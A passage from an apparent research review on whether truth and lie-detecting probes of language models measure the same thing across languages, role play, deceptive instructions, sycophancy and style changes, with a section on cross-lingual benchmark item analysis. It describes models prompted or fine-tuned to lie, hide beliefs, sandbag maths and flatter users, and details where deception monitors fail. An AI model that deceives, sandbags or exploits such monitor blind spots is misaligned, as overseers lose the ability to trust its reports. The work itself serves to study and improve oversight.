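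The labels may be a bigger problem, because a correct answer in English shares no words with a Hindi reference and so counts as a hallucination. If Mistral often answered Hindi questions in English, a probe could get a high AUROC by detecting the language of the answer. That might also explain why refitted probes reached 0.89 to 0.99 in Hindi and Hinglish but only 0.76 to 0.89 in English. Singh's result shows that something in the activations carries over to Hinglish, but a bilingual reviewer would need to relabel the answers before anyone could call it truthfulness.

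*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o instead of word overlap to judge the answers. A bilingual annotator checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 91 percent of them. The study used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Its detector is a small neural network that uses changes in hidden states and attention between layers, along with token probabilities.

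Averaged over six models and both transfer directions, AUROC was 0.605 when the language changed and 0.687 when the dataset changed within Arabic. These scores were 0.13 and 0.03 lower, respectively, than those of detectors trained on the target data. Changing both at once gave 0.619, so almost all of the loss came from changing the language.

### Why transfer can be better in one direction

Transfer results often depend on which language supplies the training data. In CrossHallu, the pattern differs from model to model.

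| Model | Tested in Arabic: Arabic-trained | Tested in Arabic: English-trained | Tested in English: English-trained | Tested in English: Arabic-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
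| SILMA-9B | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |

For Phi-4-mini, probes lose almost nothing when transferred between English and Arabic. A probe trained on English scores 0.780 on Arabic and one trained on Arabic scores 0.660 on English, but probes trained in the target language score almost the same. The two scores differ because errors are easier to detect in the model's Arabic answers. For Aya-23-8B, transfer lowers the score by 0.03 on Arabic and 0.26 on English, while for Ministral-8B the loss is larger on Arabic. With 193 test answers per language, small differences between these losses could be noise, but the results don't support a general rule that English is the best training language.

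Probe transfer can look better into the language where true and false statements are more clearly separated, even though the angle between the two languages' truth directions is the same both ways. In a linear example, let v_A and v_B be half the differences between the average activations for true and false statements in languages A and B, with lengths of 4 and 2 noise standard deviations and a cosine of 0.5. If the noise is equal in all directions, a difference-of-means probe trained in A has a loading of 2 × 0.5 = 1 in B, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. A probe trained in B has a loading of 4 × 0.5 = 2 in A, which gives an AUROC of 0.998.

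A probe that does no better than chance in its own language has nothing to transfer to another. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained grammar probes in 17 languages and found this problem in four of them. Across all 17, greater syntactic distance correlated with worse results (−0.66). Leaving out those four weakened the correlation to −0.47 and halved the variance explained. A researcher who included them would have blamed language distance for failures that came from the individual probes.

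### Thresholds across languages

None of these experiments shows whether a fixed probe can keep the same threshold in every language. Singh and Alvi and colleagues report only AUROC. Ahmad and colleagues noticed that several models strongly favored one verdict in some languages, which suggests that the intercept had shifted. To calculate accuracy, they set a separate threshold for each language at its median score. That works when half the claims are true, but an evaluator usually doesn't know the proportion in advance.

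Alansari and colleagues also found that Arabic answers had systematically lower token probabilities than English ones, so they rescaled every feature separately in each language to the same normal distribution. Like centring, this hides much of the difference in intercepts, and a monitor that receives one answer at a time can't do it.

They do report F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers flagged, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. But F1 can be high even when a detector ranks answers worse than chance. For SILMA-9B, the English-trained detector had an F1 of 0.769 on Arabic answers despite an AUROC of 0.433. The published scores imply that about 65 percent of those answers were wrong, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.786.

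F1 can also reveal a threshold problem that does not affect AUROC. On Qwen2.5-14B's Arabic answers to TruthfulQA, detectors trained on TruthfulQA and on HalluScore had almost the same AUROC, 0.706 and 0.703, but their F1 scores were 0.347 and 0.539. Wrong answers were probably more common in the HalluScore training data, which would make that detector more likely to flag answers.

Some scores can cancel part of a language shift by design. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) computes factual evidence as

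E = log q₁ − log q₀

where q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of the same claim under a factual and a non-factual condition. If a language lowers both logarithms by 5, E stays the same. Even so, the score separates true from false claims much less well in lower-resource languages, so removing this shift doesn't restore a weak loading.

Even if a detector is fully invariant across languages, users should trust its "faithful" verdicts less in a language where fewer answers are faithful. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.964 in both English and Hinglish, faithful and unfaithful answers each have the same score distribution in both languages, and the threshold is halfway between their average scores. In the normal model, it misclassifies about 10 percent of each kind of answer. Singh labelled 81.5 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's English answers as faithful, but only 5.9 percent of its Hinglish ones.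 At those rates, about 97 percent of the answers that pass the detector would be faithful in English, compared with 36 percent in Hinglish.

A researcher could run the missing test on Ahmad and colleagues' data by training a probe on the 750 English training claims, applying it to the other 750 claims in every language, and reporting the uncentred averages for true and false claims. If the noise were about the same in each language, the standard error of each intercept would be only about 0.04 noise standard deviations.

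### What professional translation adds

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, then evaluated twelve models' answers. Their results show how a truthfulness score can change meaning between languages even when the translations are good, though they concern answers rather than activations.

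A trained judge model rated 76.5 percent of the six instruction-tuned models' answers as truthful in English, 72.2 percent in Spanish, 67.1 percent in Galician and 55.1 percent in Basque. The six base models seemed more truthful in Galician (54.1 percent) than in English (46.3 percent). However, TruthfulQA counts uninformative answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful, and the base models gave these more often in Galician. The judge was also less reliable in Basque than in English: its agreement with human raters, corrected for chance, was 0.60 in Basque and 0.74 in English.

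A translated item can keep its truth value and still function differently in the new language, which a check for accuracy wouldn't reveal. The translators rendered most proverbs literally, so the question about the benefits of eating an apple a day appears in languages that may not have the proverb. The correct answer is the same, but a wrong answer may no longer be tempting. The translators also kept questions about American law so that the versions would stay parallel.

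Machine translation gave almost the same averages, 71.3 percent in Spanish and 56.1 percent in Basque. But in each experiment, about 100 of the 817 questions got a different truthfulness label depending on the translation. These differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Machine translation may therefore be good enough for comparing averages, but a matched analysis of individual items would be less reliable.

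The most useful step for probe studies would be to have bilingual reviewers judge whether each translated statement is true, without seeing the original or its label. This would estimate ε directly. If they found no reversed labels in a random sample of 300 statements, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent. Reviewers could also catch unnatural wording and missing case endings, which don't change the label but could still affect the activations.

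Back-translation, in which someone translates the text back into English, is a cheaper but weaker check. A good translator may correct an error in the process, and a stilted, literal translation can become perfect English when translated back. Alvi and colleagues relied on back-translation for French and Amharic, while native speakers among them checked the Bangla directly.

Back-translation could also serve as a control. A researcher could apply the English probe to the original statements, their French translations and the back-translations into English. If the probe failed on the French but worked on the back-translations, lost meaning in translation would be less likely to explain the failure. If it failed on both, the researcher should check the translations before drawing any conclusion about French.

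## Experiments with role play, deceptive instructions and sycophancy

A model may assert that the Earth is flat because it is mistaken, because someone told it to lie, or because it is playing a flat-earther. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so a rare token or a faulty translation can't explain a difference in probe scores. The model's reason for saying it changes, and so does the relation between what the model asserts and what it believes.

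| Why the model asserts "The Earth is flat" | Correct reading for a belief probe | Correct reading for a lie probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is mistaken | Believed | Honest |
| It is following an instruction to lie | Not believed | Lie |
| It is agreeing with a user despite knowing better | Not believed | Lie |
| It is playing a role and keeps its own belief | Not believed | Depends on the definition of lying |
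| It is playing a role and has adopted the belief | Believed | Honest |

When a model starts to say things it knows are false, a truth or belief probe's scores should stay the same and a lie probe's scores should change. In the last row, however, a belief probe's scores should change too. A change in scores is an invariance failure only if the construct stayed the same, and the experiments differ in how well they establish that.

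### Eight probes tested on role play

Von Klinski and colleagues assembled 1,486 yes-or-no questions for 15 personas with false beliefs, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models answered each question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, Llama answered no as an assistant and yes as the conspiracy theorist. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as assistants and wrongly in character.

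In these data, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore also inserted both answers after the persona prompt and, as a check, both after the assistant prompt. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama, where 1 means true answers always get the more honest score. The first two rows are versions of one probe. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the role-play probe and a version of the instruction probe.

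| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Both after the assistant prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions, main axis of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 |
| Nearly the same data, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
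| Role-play scenarios with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies in the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

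When each answer follows its own prompt, six of the nine older versions seem to score role play as lying, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. After the persona prompt, three versions fall below 0.5, meaning they tend to rate the true answer as the lie. The same three do well after the assistant prompt, so inserting ready-made text can't be the cause of the low AUROCs.

All three columns compare the same pairs of answers, so they can be used to estimate intercepts as well as loadings. In the normal model used earlier, an AUROC corresponds to a distance of √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) noise standard deviations between two averages. For the "Did you lie?" probe, if the average for true answers after the assistant prompt is set to 0, the average is −3.3 for false answers after that prompt, −1.8 for false answers after the persona prompt, and −2.4 for true answers after the persona prompt.

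| Probe | Loading, assistant prompt | Loading, persona prompt | Intercept shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements as chat replies | 1.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Replies in the same conversation | 1.6 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Instructions, logistic regression | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| New probe | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

These figures are rough, because the published AUROCs are averages over 15 personas and the noise may not be equal. Still, two probes that von Klinski and colleagues describe as quite stable, the one trained on chat replies and the one trained on replies in the same conversation, each lose about 40 percent of their loading, which is a failure of metric invariance. The AUROC of the probe trained on chat replies goes from 0.899 to 0.885 when both answers follow the persona prompt, but it is fairer to compare 0.885 with the 0.976 it reaches after the assistant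 prompt.

The result for the "Did you lie?" probe is better classed as an invariance failure than explained by beliefs the model has adopted from the persona. If the probe were following such beliefs, a false answer given in character should look about as honest as a true answer given by the assistant, but it scores 1.8 standard deviations lower. After the persona prompt, the true answer and the false one both look like lies, the true one slightly more so. The instruction probe also fails as a measure of belief, although its shift of a whole standard deviation would be reasonable if the probe were meant to detect unusual instructions.

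### How far training data decide the construct

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many probes fail to distinguish honesty from obedience. They asked models for a sum in a required format, such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, (13), with a wrong answer in the right ones, [11]. On Llama, every older probe version except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?" tended to score the wrong answer as more honest, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39.

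This test shows which influence is stronger. Suppose the score is

s = τ + λη + κc + ε

where η is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is +1 for an answer that follows the format and −1 for one that doesn't. In the test, c is always −η, so the loading is λ − κ. An AUROC below 0.5 means that κ is larger than λ, but λ may still be positive. Adding correct answers in the right brackets and wrong answers in the wrong ones would give λ + κ, from which a researcher could work out both.

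The training data confound the two influences because a model that states a falsehood usually also breaks a general rule to be honest. The new probe's training data also include questions where the system prompt requires a wrong answer, for instance "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. Adding these questions to the city and translation statements raised the chat-reply probe's AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the bracket test, and from 0.885 to 0.975 on answers after the persona prompt. The perfect score is unsurprising because the new examples were designed to remove the correlation with obedience. The gain on personas is better evidence because the training data contained none of them.

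The token at which the probe is read also matters. When the researchers kept the plain statements but read the end-of-turn marker instead of the last token of the statement, AUROC after the persona prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898. Results also depend on the language model. In another test, the system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree. The chat-reply probe's AUROC for the correct answer was 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 27B and 1.000 on Gemma 4 31B. With the same training statements, the probe therefore followed Nora's belief in Gemma 3 and the facts in Gemma 4. The test used only 100 pairs of very similar sums, which makes extreme values more likely, but a complete reversal is still hard to attribute to chance.

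The known confounders don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for obedience, persona belief and the likelihood of the text, yet scored 0.171 on answers after the persona prompt. The new probe did worst on fictional worlds, falling to 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. This may be because the models' training data contains so much about these worlds that fictional facts are hard to separate from real ones.

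### When two labels are the same label

When two labels always agree in the training data, a probe could be tracking either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing. It occurs on ally trials of the secret-bit game, where the true bit is always the required answer. If the model also plays correctly, its actual output matches both labels, so the probe could be tracking that instead. Testing on held-out ally trials can't distinguish these possibilities, because the labels agree there too.

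The AUROC of 0.006 reported earlier for rival trials is an invariance failure if the probe is supposed to measure the true bit. If the probe is supposed to measure the required answer, the same scores correctly reflect a change in that answer. A low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the fact.

The remedy is to train on contexts where the labels disagree, but this requires labelled examples of deception, which an evaluator may not have. Training on ally and rival trials together also doubled the number of examples, and no comparison held that number equal, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. In the main experiments, the model also had to answer in letters whose meaning changed from trial to trial, so no letter always stood for 1. Layer choice matters too. In the models where the ally-trained probe reversed at the final layer, it decoded the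 true bit perfectly at earlier layers.

Refitting adds a further ambiguity. Two of the 14 system prompts described earlier produced almost the same rate of false answers to rivals, 80.3 and 80.5 percent, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Across all 12 pairs of prompts with similar rates, the refitted AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335, compared with 0.025 for one fixed probe. The paper therefore recommends scoring one fixed direction alongside the refitted ones. It also recommends reporting false answers separately for each value of the true bit, because a model that always tells rivals "1" is wrong half the time even though its answer doesn't depend on the bit.

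### Instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, compared three system prompts that described the model as honest, dishonest, or simply an AI assistant. The model had to label factual statements "True" or "False", and the dishonest prompt told it to label them incorrectly. Linear probes predicted the instructed answer well under all three prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the models keep the factual information and that later layers switch the answer.

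However, they trained a separate probe for each prompt. Under the dishonest prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of w turns a probe for the truth into an equally accurate probe for the instructed answer, and vice versa. The results support configural invariance, but they can't show whether the direction stays the same, reverses or changes in some other way between prompts. Testing the probe from the honest prompt, unchanged, on the dishonest one would help distinguish these possibilities.

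Long and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a small number of more interpretable features. The average features were similar for the honest and neutral prompts, with cosines above 0.95, but quite different for the dishonest prompt, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. They interpret this as a reorientation of the truth axis. But averaging over roughly equal numbers of true and false statements cancels most of the difference between them, so the averages mainly reflect the midpoint m, which affects a probe's intercept and not its loading. Some change in m is inevitable because the prompts contain different words.

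Nor does an instruction to lie guarantee a lie. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers fell from 97 percent under the honest prompt to 10 percent under the dishonest one, whereas Mistral-7B's fell only from 96 to 92 percent. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often the label "told to lie" matches the label "lied" when both instructions are equally common:

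agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_dishonest]

Here d is the share of lies under each instruction. If every wrong answer counts as a lie, agreement is 93 percent for Llama but 52 percent for Mistral, barely better than chance. A lie probe that gave Mistral's answers similar scores under both prompts would be right, but it would fail an evaluation that used the instructions as labels.

### Probes for different kinds of deception

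The choice of instructions has a large effect on how well a probe performs. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to tell whether a statement followed an honest or a dishonest system prompt. They varied the pair of prompts, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of facts explained 2.5 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0 percent.

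Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not the content of a statement. But the same statements appear after both prompts, so content can't predict the label and would probably have little effect even if this conclusion were wrong. The design also doesn't show whether the probes detect an intention or just the instruction, because every training example contains an instruction that matches its label, whether or not the model would have acted on it.

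In one example, a system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard instruction probe flagged the model's truthful reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honesty as deception when the role calls for a lie. That would fit the results of the bracket test and the probe's AUROC of 0.374 on MASK questions whose answers the model knew. The pressure prompts don't change the facts or, as far as the neutral questions can show, the model's belief, so this is an invariance failure for a lie probe.

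Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. Hindsight inflates that figure, but the probe that did best on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, against about 6 percent expected by chance.

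They also published something close to the raw material for a factor analysis, the correlations between the probes' scores.

| Group of probes | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | On its own |

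The high correlation in the first row could mean that the six names refer to one construct, but it could also come from differences between datasets, because it pools replies from all of them. Two probes that are uncorrelated within each dataset will still have correlated pooled scores if both score the same datasets higher. The correlation is 0.5 when the shared differences between datasets have the same variance as the scores within them. A factor model would need correlations calculated within each dataset, and separately for honest and deceptive replies. Probes that correlate just as strongly on honest replies alone have something in common besides their response to deception.

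Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate the labels in each of those nine. The weakness is in transfer between datasets. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a probe for the kind of deception that concerns them. This is sensible, but a specialised probe still needs an invariance test within its own kind, because even white lies vary in wording and situation.

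Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably mislead without asserting anything false. A truth probe that gives such a statement a high score is measuring truth correctly, but it is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of deception.

### Changes of style

A deception probe fails an invariance test if its performance depends on the style of the model's answers while the model still follows the instruction to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes under eight changes of style on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the original data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Adding several styles to the training data restored their average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen.

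The recovery shows that the original probes missed a usable direction, so Kumar blames the narrow training data rather than the use of linear probes.

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because one component of the activations gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. But a linear probe that uses five components still combines them into one vector w, so the result doesn't rule out a single direction that works. Kumar's failed transfers between datasets are more relevant. AUROC fell as low as 0.147, according to *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a LessWrong post that reports similar reversals. In its experiment, probes trained on role play and tested on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) scored below 0.28 on all five models. Flipping the sign would give AUROCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but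 an evaluator would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to flip it.

Probes may fail to generalize because they rely on superficial features of the training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions a probe weights most heavily tend to encode such features, while the directions that transfer to new data encode the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. Restricting probes to directions that a language model classified as transferable closed 78 percent of the gap to the best achievable choice of directions on reports about insider trading, but only 25 percent on sandbagging.

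### Checking that a liar believes otherwise

When a model is prompted to lie, its ordinary answers still show what it believes, but fine-tuning it to lie can change the beliefs themselves. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may just have learned a fixed response. A lie probe that does not flag the answer is wrong only if the model is lying. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and finds little evidence that most of them held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict.

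The 13 models trained for the study cover seven hidden behaviours. In one, the model assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers verified the models' beliefs using the same kind of written reasoning that the models had been trained on, so they also tested whether the beliefs affected unrelated tasks. Translating "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, requires choosing a masculine or feminine participle. Models trained to hide a belief about gender used the expected gender in 60 percent of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B, and in 78 percent when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new problems. Four of the behaviours had no comparable test, so the evidence of belief is weaker for them.

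The table compares these trained liars with models that the researchers only prompted to lie. Values are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

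The two probes have the same AUROC on the trained models but very different balanced accuracies. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 with the best threshold. The "Did you lie?" probe comes close to that, but the instruction probe reaches only 0.52, little better than guessing. Both thresholds were set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat replies. Much of the instruction probe's remaining error therefore seems to come from its threshold, in addition to its weaker loading.

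Small choices in setting that threshold can have large effects. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the instruction probe, they found that the original code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector classifies each reply by its average token score. Correcting this, without changing the models or the probe's direction, reduced the share of role-play lies caught from 96 to 73.2 percent.

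To test whether the training or the behaviour caused the decline, the researchers put the gender secret in the system prompt of a model that had not been trained on it. The instruction probe was again at chance, so it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the lie comes from training or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Where the belief checks hold, both probes' failures are failures of invariance, because the model is still denying something it believes.

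Sycophancy needs the same kind of check. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary truths barely detected sycophantic lies, but a model that defers to an expert may also have learned something from the expert's answer. A researcher could leave the expert's claim in the conversation and ask a neutral question on behalf of someone else. If the model returns to its first answer, its agreement was probably insincere, and a truth probe should still score the claim as false. Otherwise, a higher truth score may be correct. One of Cooney and colleagues' models gives uncritical praise only to users who seem to be researchers at Anthropic, but they test whether the model lies about doing this, not whether it believes the praise.

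### Three wordings of the same question

The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question, so its score may depend on that question's wording. Cooney and colleagues trained three versions of the probe and compared them on prompted lies.

| Follow-up question | Median balanced accuracy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
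| Did you lie? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Were you being honest? | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Was the answer truthful? | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The medians are close, but individual models differ by up to 0.14, and no wording is best for all of them. Ranking DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 4B by how many of their lies a probe detects gives opposite results for the first two questions.

These are refitted probes, so the similar medians don't show that one detector works for all three wordings. Applying a single probe to all three would be a good test, because a model that admits lying answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other two. A probe that partly detects the word "yes" could do well on the question it was trained with and give reversed results on the others. Psychologists similarly include reverse-worded items in questionnaires to catch people who agree with everything.

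The questions also differ in how they treat honest mistakes, which are neither lies nor truthful answers. Cooney and colleagues kept only prompted questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, which leaves few honest mistakes in the data. The correct answers to "Did you lie?" and "Was the answer truthful?" are therefore almost always opposite. Adding questions that the model sincerely gets wrong would show whether the three versions measure honesty or truth.

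## Psychometric analyses of models' answers

Researchers have tested language models' answers for measurement invariance but have not yet tested probe scores this way. Answers suit the many-models design because, unlike probe scores, they can all come from the same test. But an answer also depends on how the model handles the question's format, so a failed invariance test may reflect the format more than the construct.

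### Translated questions in up to eleven languages

Dhar and colleagues gave 102 models the 250 school mathematics problems of a benchmark called MGSM in 11 languages. They gave 103 models 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, which covers subjects from medicine to business, in seven languages. All the models were instruction-tuned, had fewer than 20 billion parameters and ranked high on a public leaderboard. For each language, and each subject area of Global MMLU, the researchers fitted the one-parameter and two-parameter models described earlier and a three-parameter version:

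P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ξ − b)))

Here ξ is the ability of the language model, and a and b are discrimination and difficulty as before. The new guessing parameter c is the chance that a very weak model gets the question right. The table gives the average rank correlation of each parameter between pairs of languages.

| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
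| Guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Discrimination corresponds to a loading, so the last row is evidence against metric invariance. That evidence would be weak if all questions had about the same discrimination, because their order would then be mostly noise. To check, the researchers split the models into random halves and refitted the MGSM data in each language. Discrimination had an average rank correlation of 0.61 between the halves, which implies a reliability of about 2 × 0.61/1.61 = 0.76 for the full set of models. Correcting for noise would raise the correlation between languages only from 0.10 to about 0.14. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore do so poorly in translation.

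Similar languages could inflate the agreement on difficulty. Dhar and colleagues removed the Indo-European languages to test this and found that Kendall's W, a measure of agreement across all languages at once, rose from 0.544 to 0.560 on MGSM. They conclude that similar languages weren't responsible for the agreement. However, with m languages and an average rank correlation of ρ,

W = 1/m + ρ(1 − 1/m)

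so W can rise just because there are fewer languages. Converting back to ρ, the average correlation actually fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU. Similar languages do account for some of the agreement.

The researchers tested for differential item functioning (DIF) by comparing each language with English. As anchors, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages (63 of the 250 in MGSM). They used these anchors to put both languages on one scale, then tested the other items for a change in difficulty (b). On average, 48.3 percent of the tested MGSM items showed significant DIF, and the highest rate was 63 percent, in Swahili and Telugu. The average for Global MMLU was 31.8 percent, but Swahili raised it considerably, with a rate of 69 percent compared with an average of 24 percent for the other five languages.

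The average shift in difficulty, ignoring its direction, was 1.14 on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem in English, making the problem harder by 1.14 lowers that chance to 24 percent. Part of each average is noise, because random errors don't cancel when their signs are dropped. With about 100 independent models and success rates near 50 percent, noise alone would produce an average shift of roughly 0.2.

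Global MMLU had larger shifts in difficulty than MGSM, but fewer of them were significant. This is probably because a question's difficulty is hard to estimate when nearly every model answers it correctly, so even a large shift may not reach significance. Precision may also explain why science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions had the highest rate of DIF, 45 percent, although Dhar and colleagues describe these subjects as the most stable across languages. Only 33 percent of business questions showed DIF, but their average shift was larger. The percentage of significant items is therefore a poor guide to which subject translation affects most.

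### Anchors picked for their stability

Anchor items should work the same way in both languages. Dhar and colleagues had no outside evidence about which items did, and they chose the anchors from the same data they then tested, using a criterion closely related to differential item functioning (DIF).

This exaggerates the percentages somewhat. The figure of 48.3 percent applies only to the less stable three quarters of MGSM. If none of the anchors had DIF, the figure would be 36 percent for the whole benchmark and about 24 percent for Global MMLU. Removing stable items also raises the false alarm rate among the rest, but only slightly, for example from 5 percent over all items to at most 6.7 percent among those tested.

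Tests of this kind can't detect a bias that affects all items equally. Uniformly clumsy Swahili translations, for instance, would look like lower ability in Swahili. The researchers conclude that the instability belongs to particular items and is not a language-wide effect. Their test supports the claim about particular items, but it can't rule out a language-wide effect because it removes such effects before looking for DIF.

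Conversely, if only the anchors became harder, all the other items would seem to become easier. An average that ignores the direction of the shifts can't show this, so it would help to publish the signed average too. Very easy and very hard items may also tend to keep their ranks. A problem that almost every model solves will stay near the easy end in any language, even if its difficulty changes a lot. Such items make poor anchors because their difficulty estimates are imprecise.

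The one-parameter model can even show DIF where there is none. Suppose a question has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0 in both English and Swahili, and a typical language model has an ability of 1 in English and −1 in Swahili. It would answer correctly 88 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Swahili. With discrimination fixed at 1, the one-parameter model can match those rates only with difficulties of −1 in English and 1 in Swahili, a false shift of two points. The error grows with the gap in ability, so it might contribute to the high rates of DIF in Swahili and Telugu if the models are weak in those languages. The two-parameter model would avoid this error, but the researchers found no items with stable enough discrimination to serve as its anchors.

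A researcher could make the anchors more credible by choosing them using data from half of the models and testing the items on the other half. Bilingual reviewers could also choose the anchors without seeing any answers.

### Language models as a population

The significance tests treat about 100 models as independent test-takers, but many models descend from the same few base models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) raise this as an unsolved problem in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many derived from very few pretrained ones, and nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be.

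Related models that fail on the same questions provide less information than the same number of independent models. Suppose the 102 models came from families of about ten, and errors on a question had a correlation of 0.3 between models in the same family, after accounting for ability. The 102 models would then provide as much information as about 102/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 28 independent models, and the true standard errors would be almost twice the calculated ones. On an item of medium difficulty, the smallest significant shift would rise from about 0.55 to 1.06, before any correction for multiple tests. Many items would no longer qualify as showing DIF.

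Fitting each language separately also introduces an error in the opposite direction, making the standard errors too large. The same models answered in both languages, so an unusual weakness on one question probably appears in both and partly cancels out in the comparison, which separate fits don't account for. Resampling whole families of models, while keeping each model's answers in the two languages together, would address both problems. It would also improve on the check with random halves, which can put closely related models in both halves and so overstate how well the results would hold for new families.

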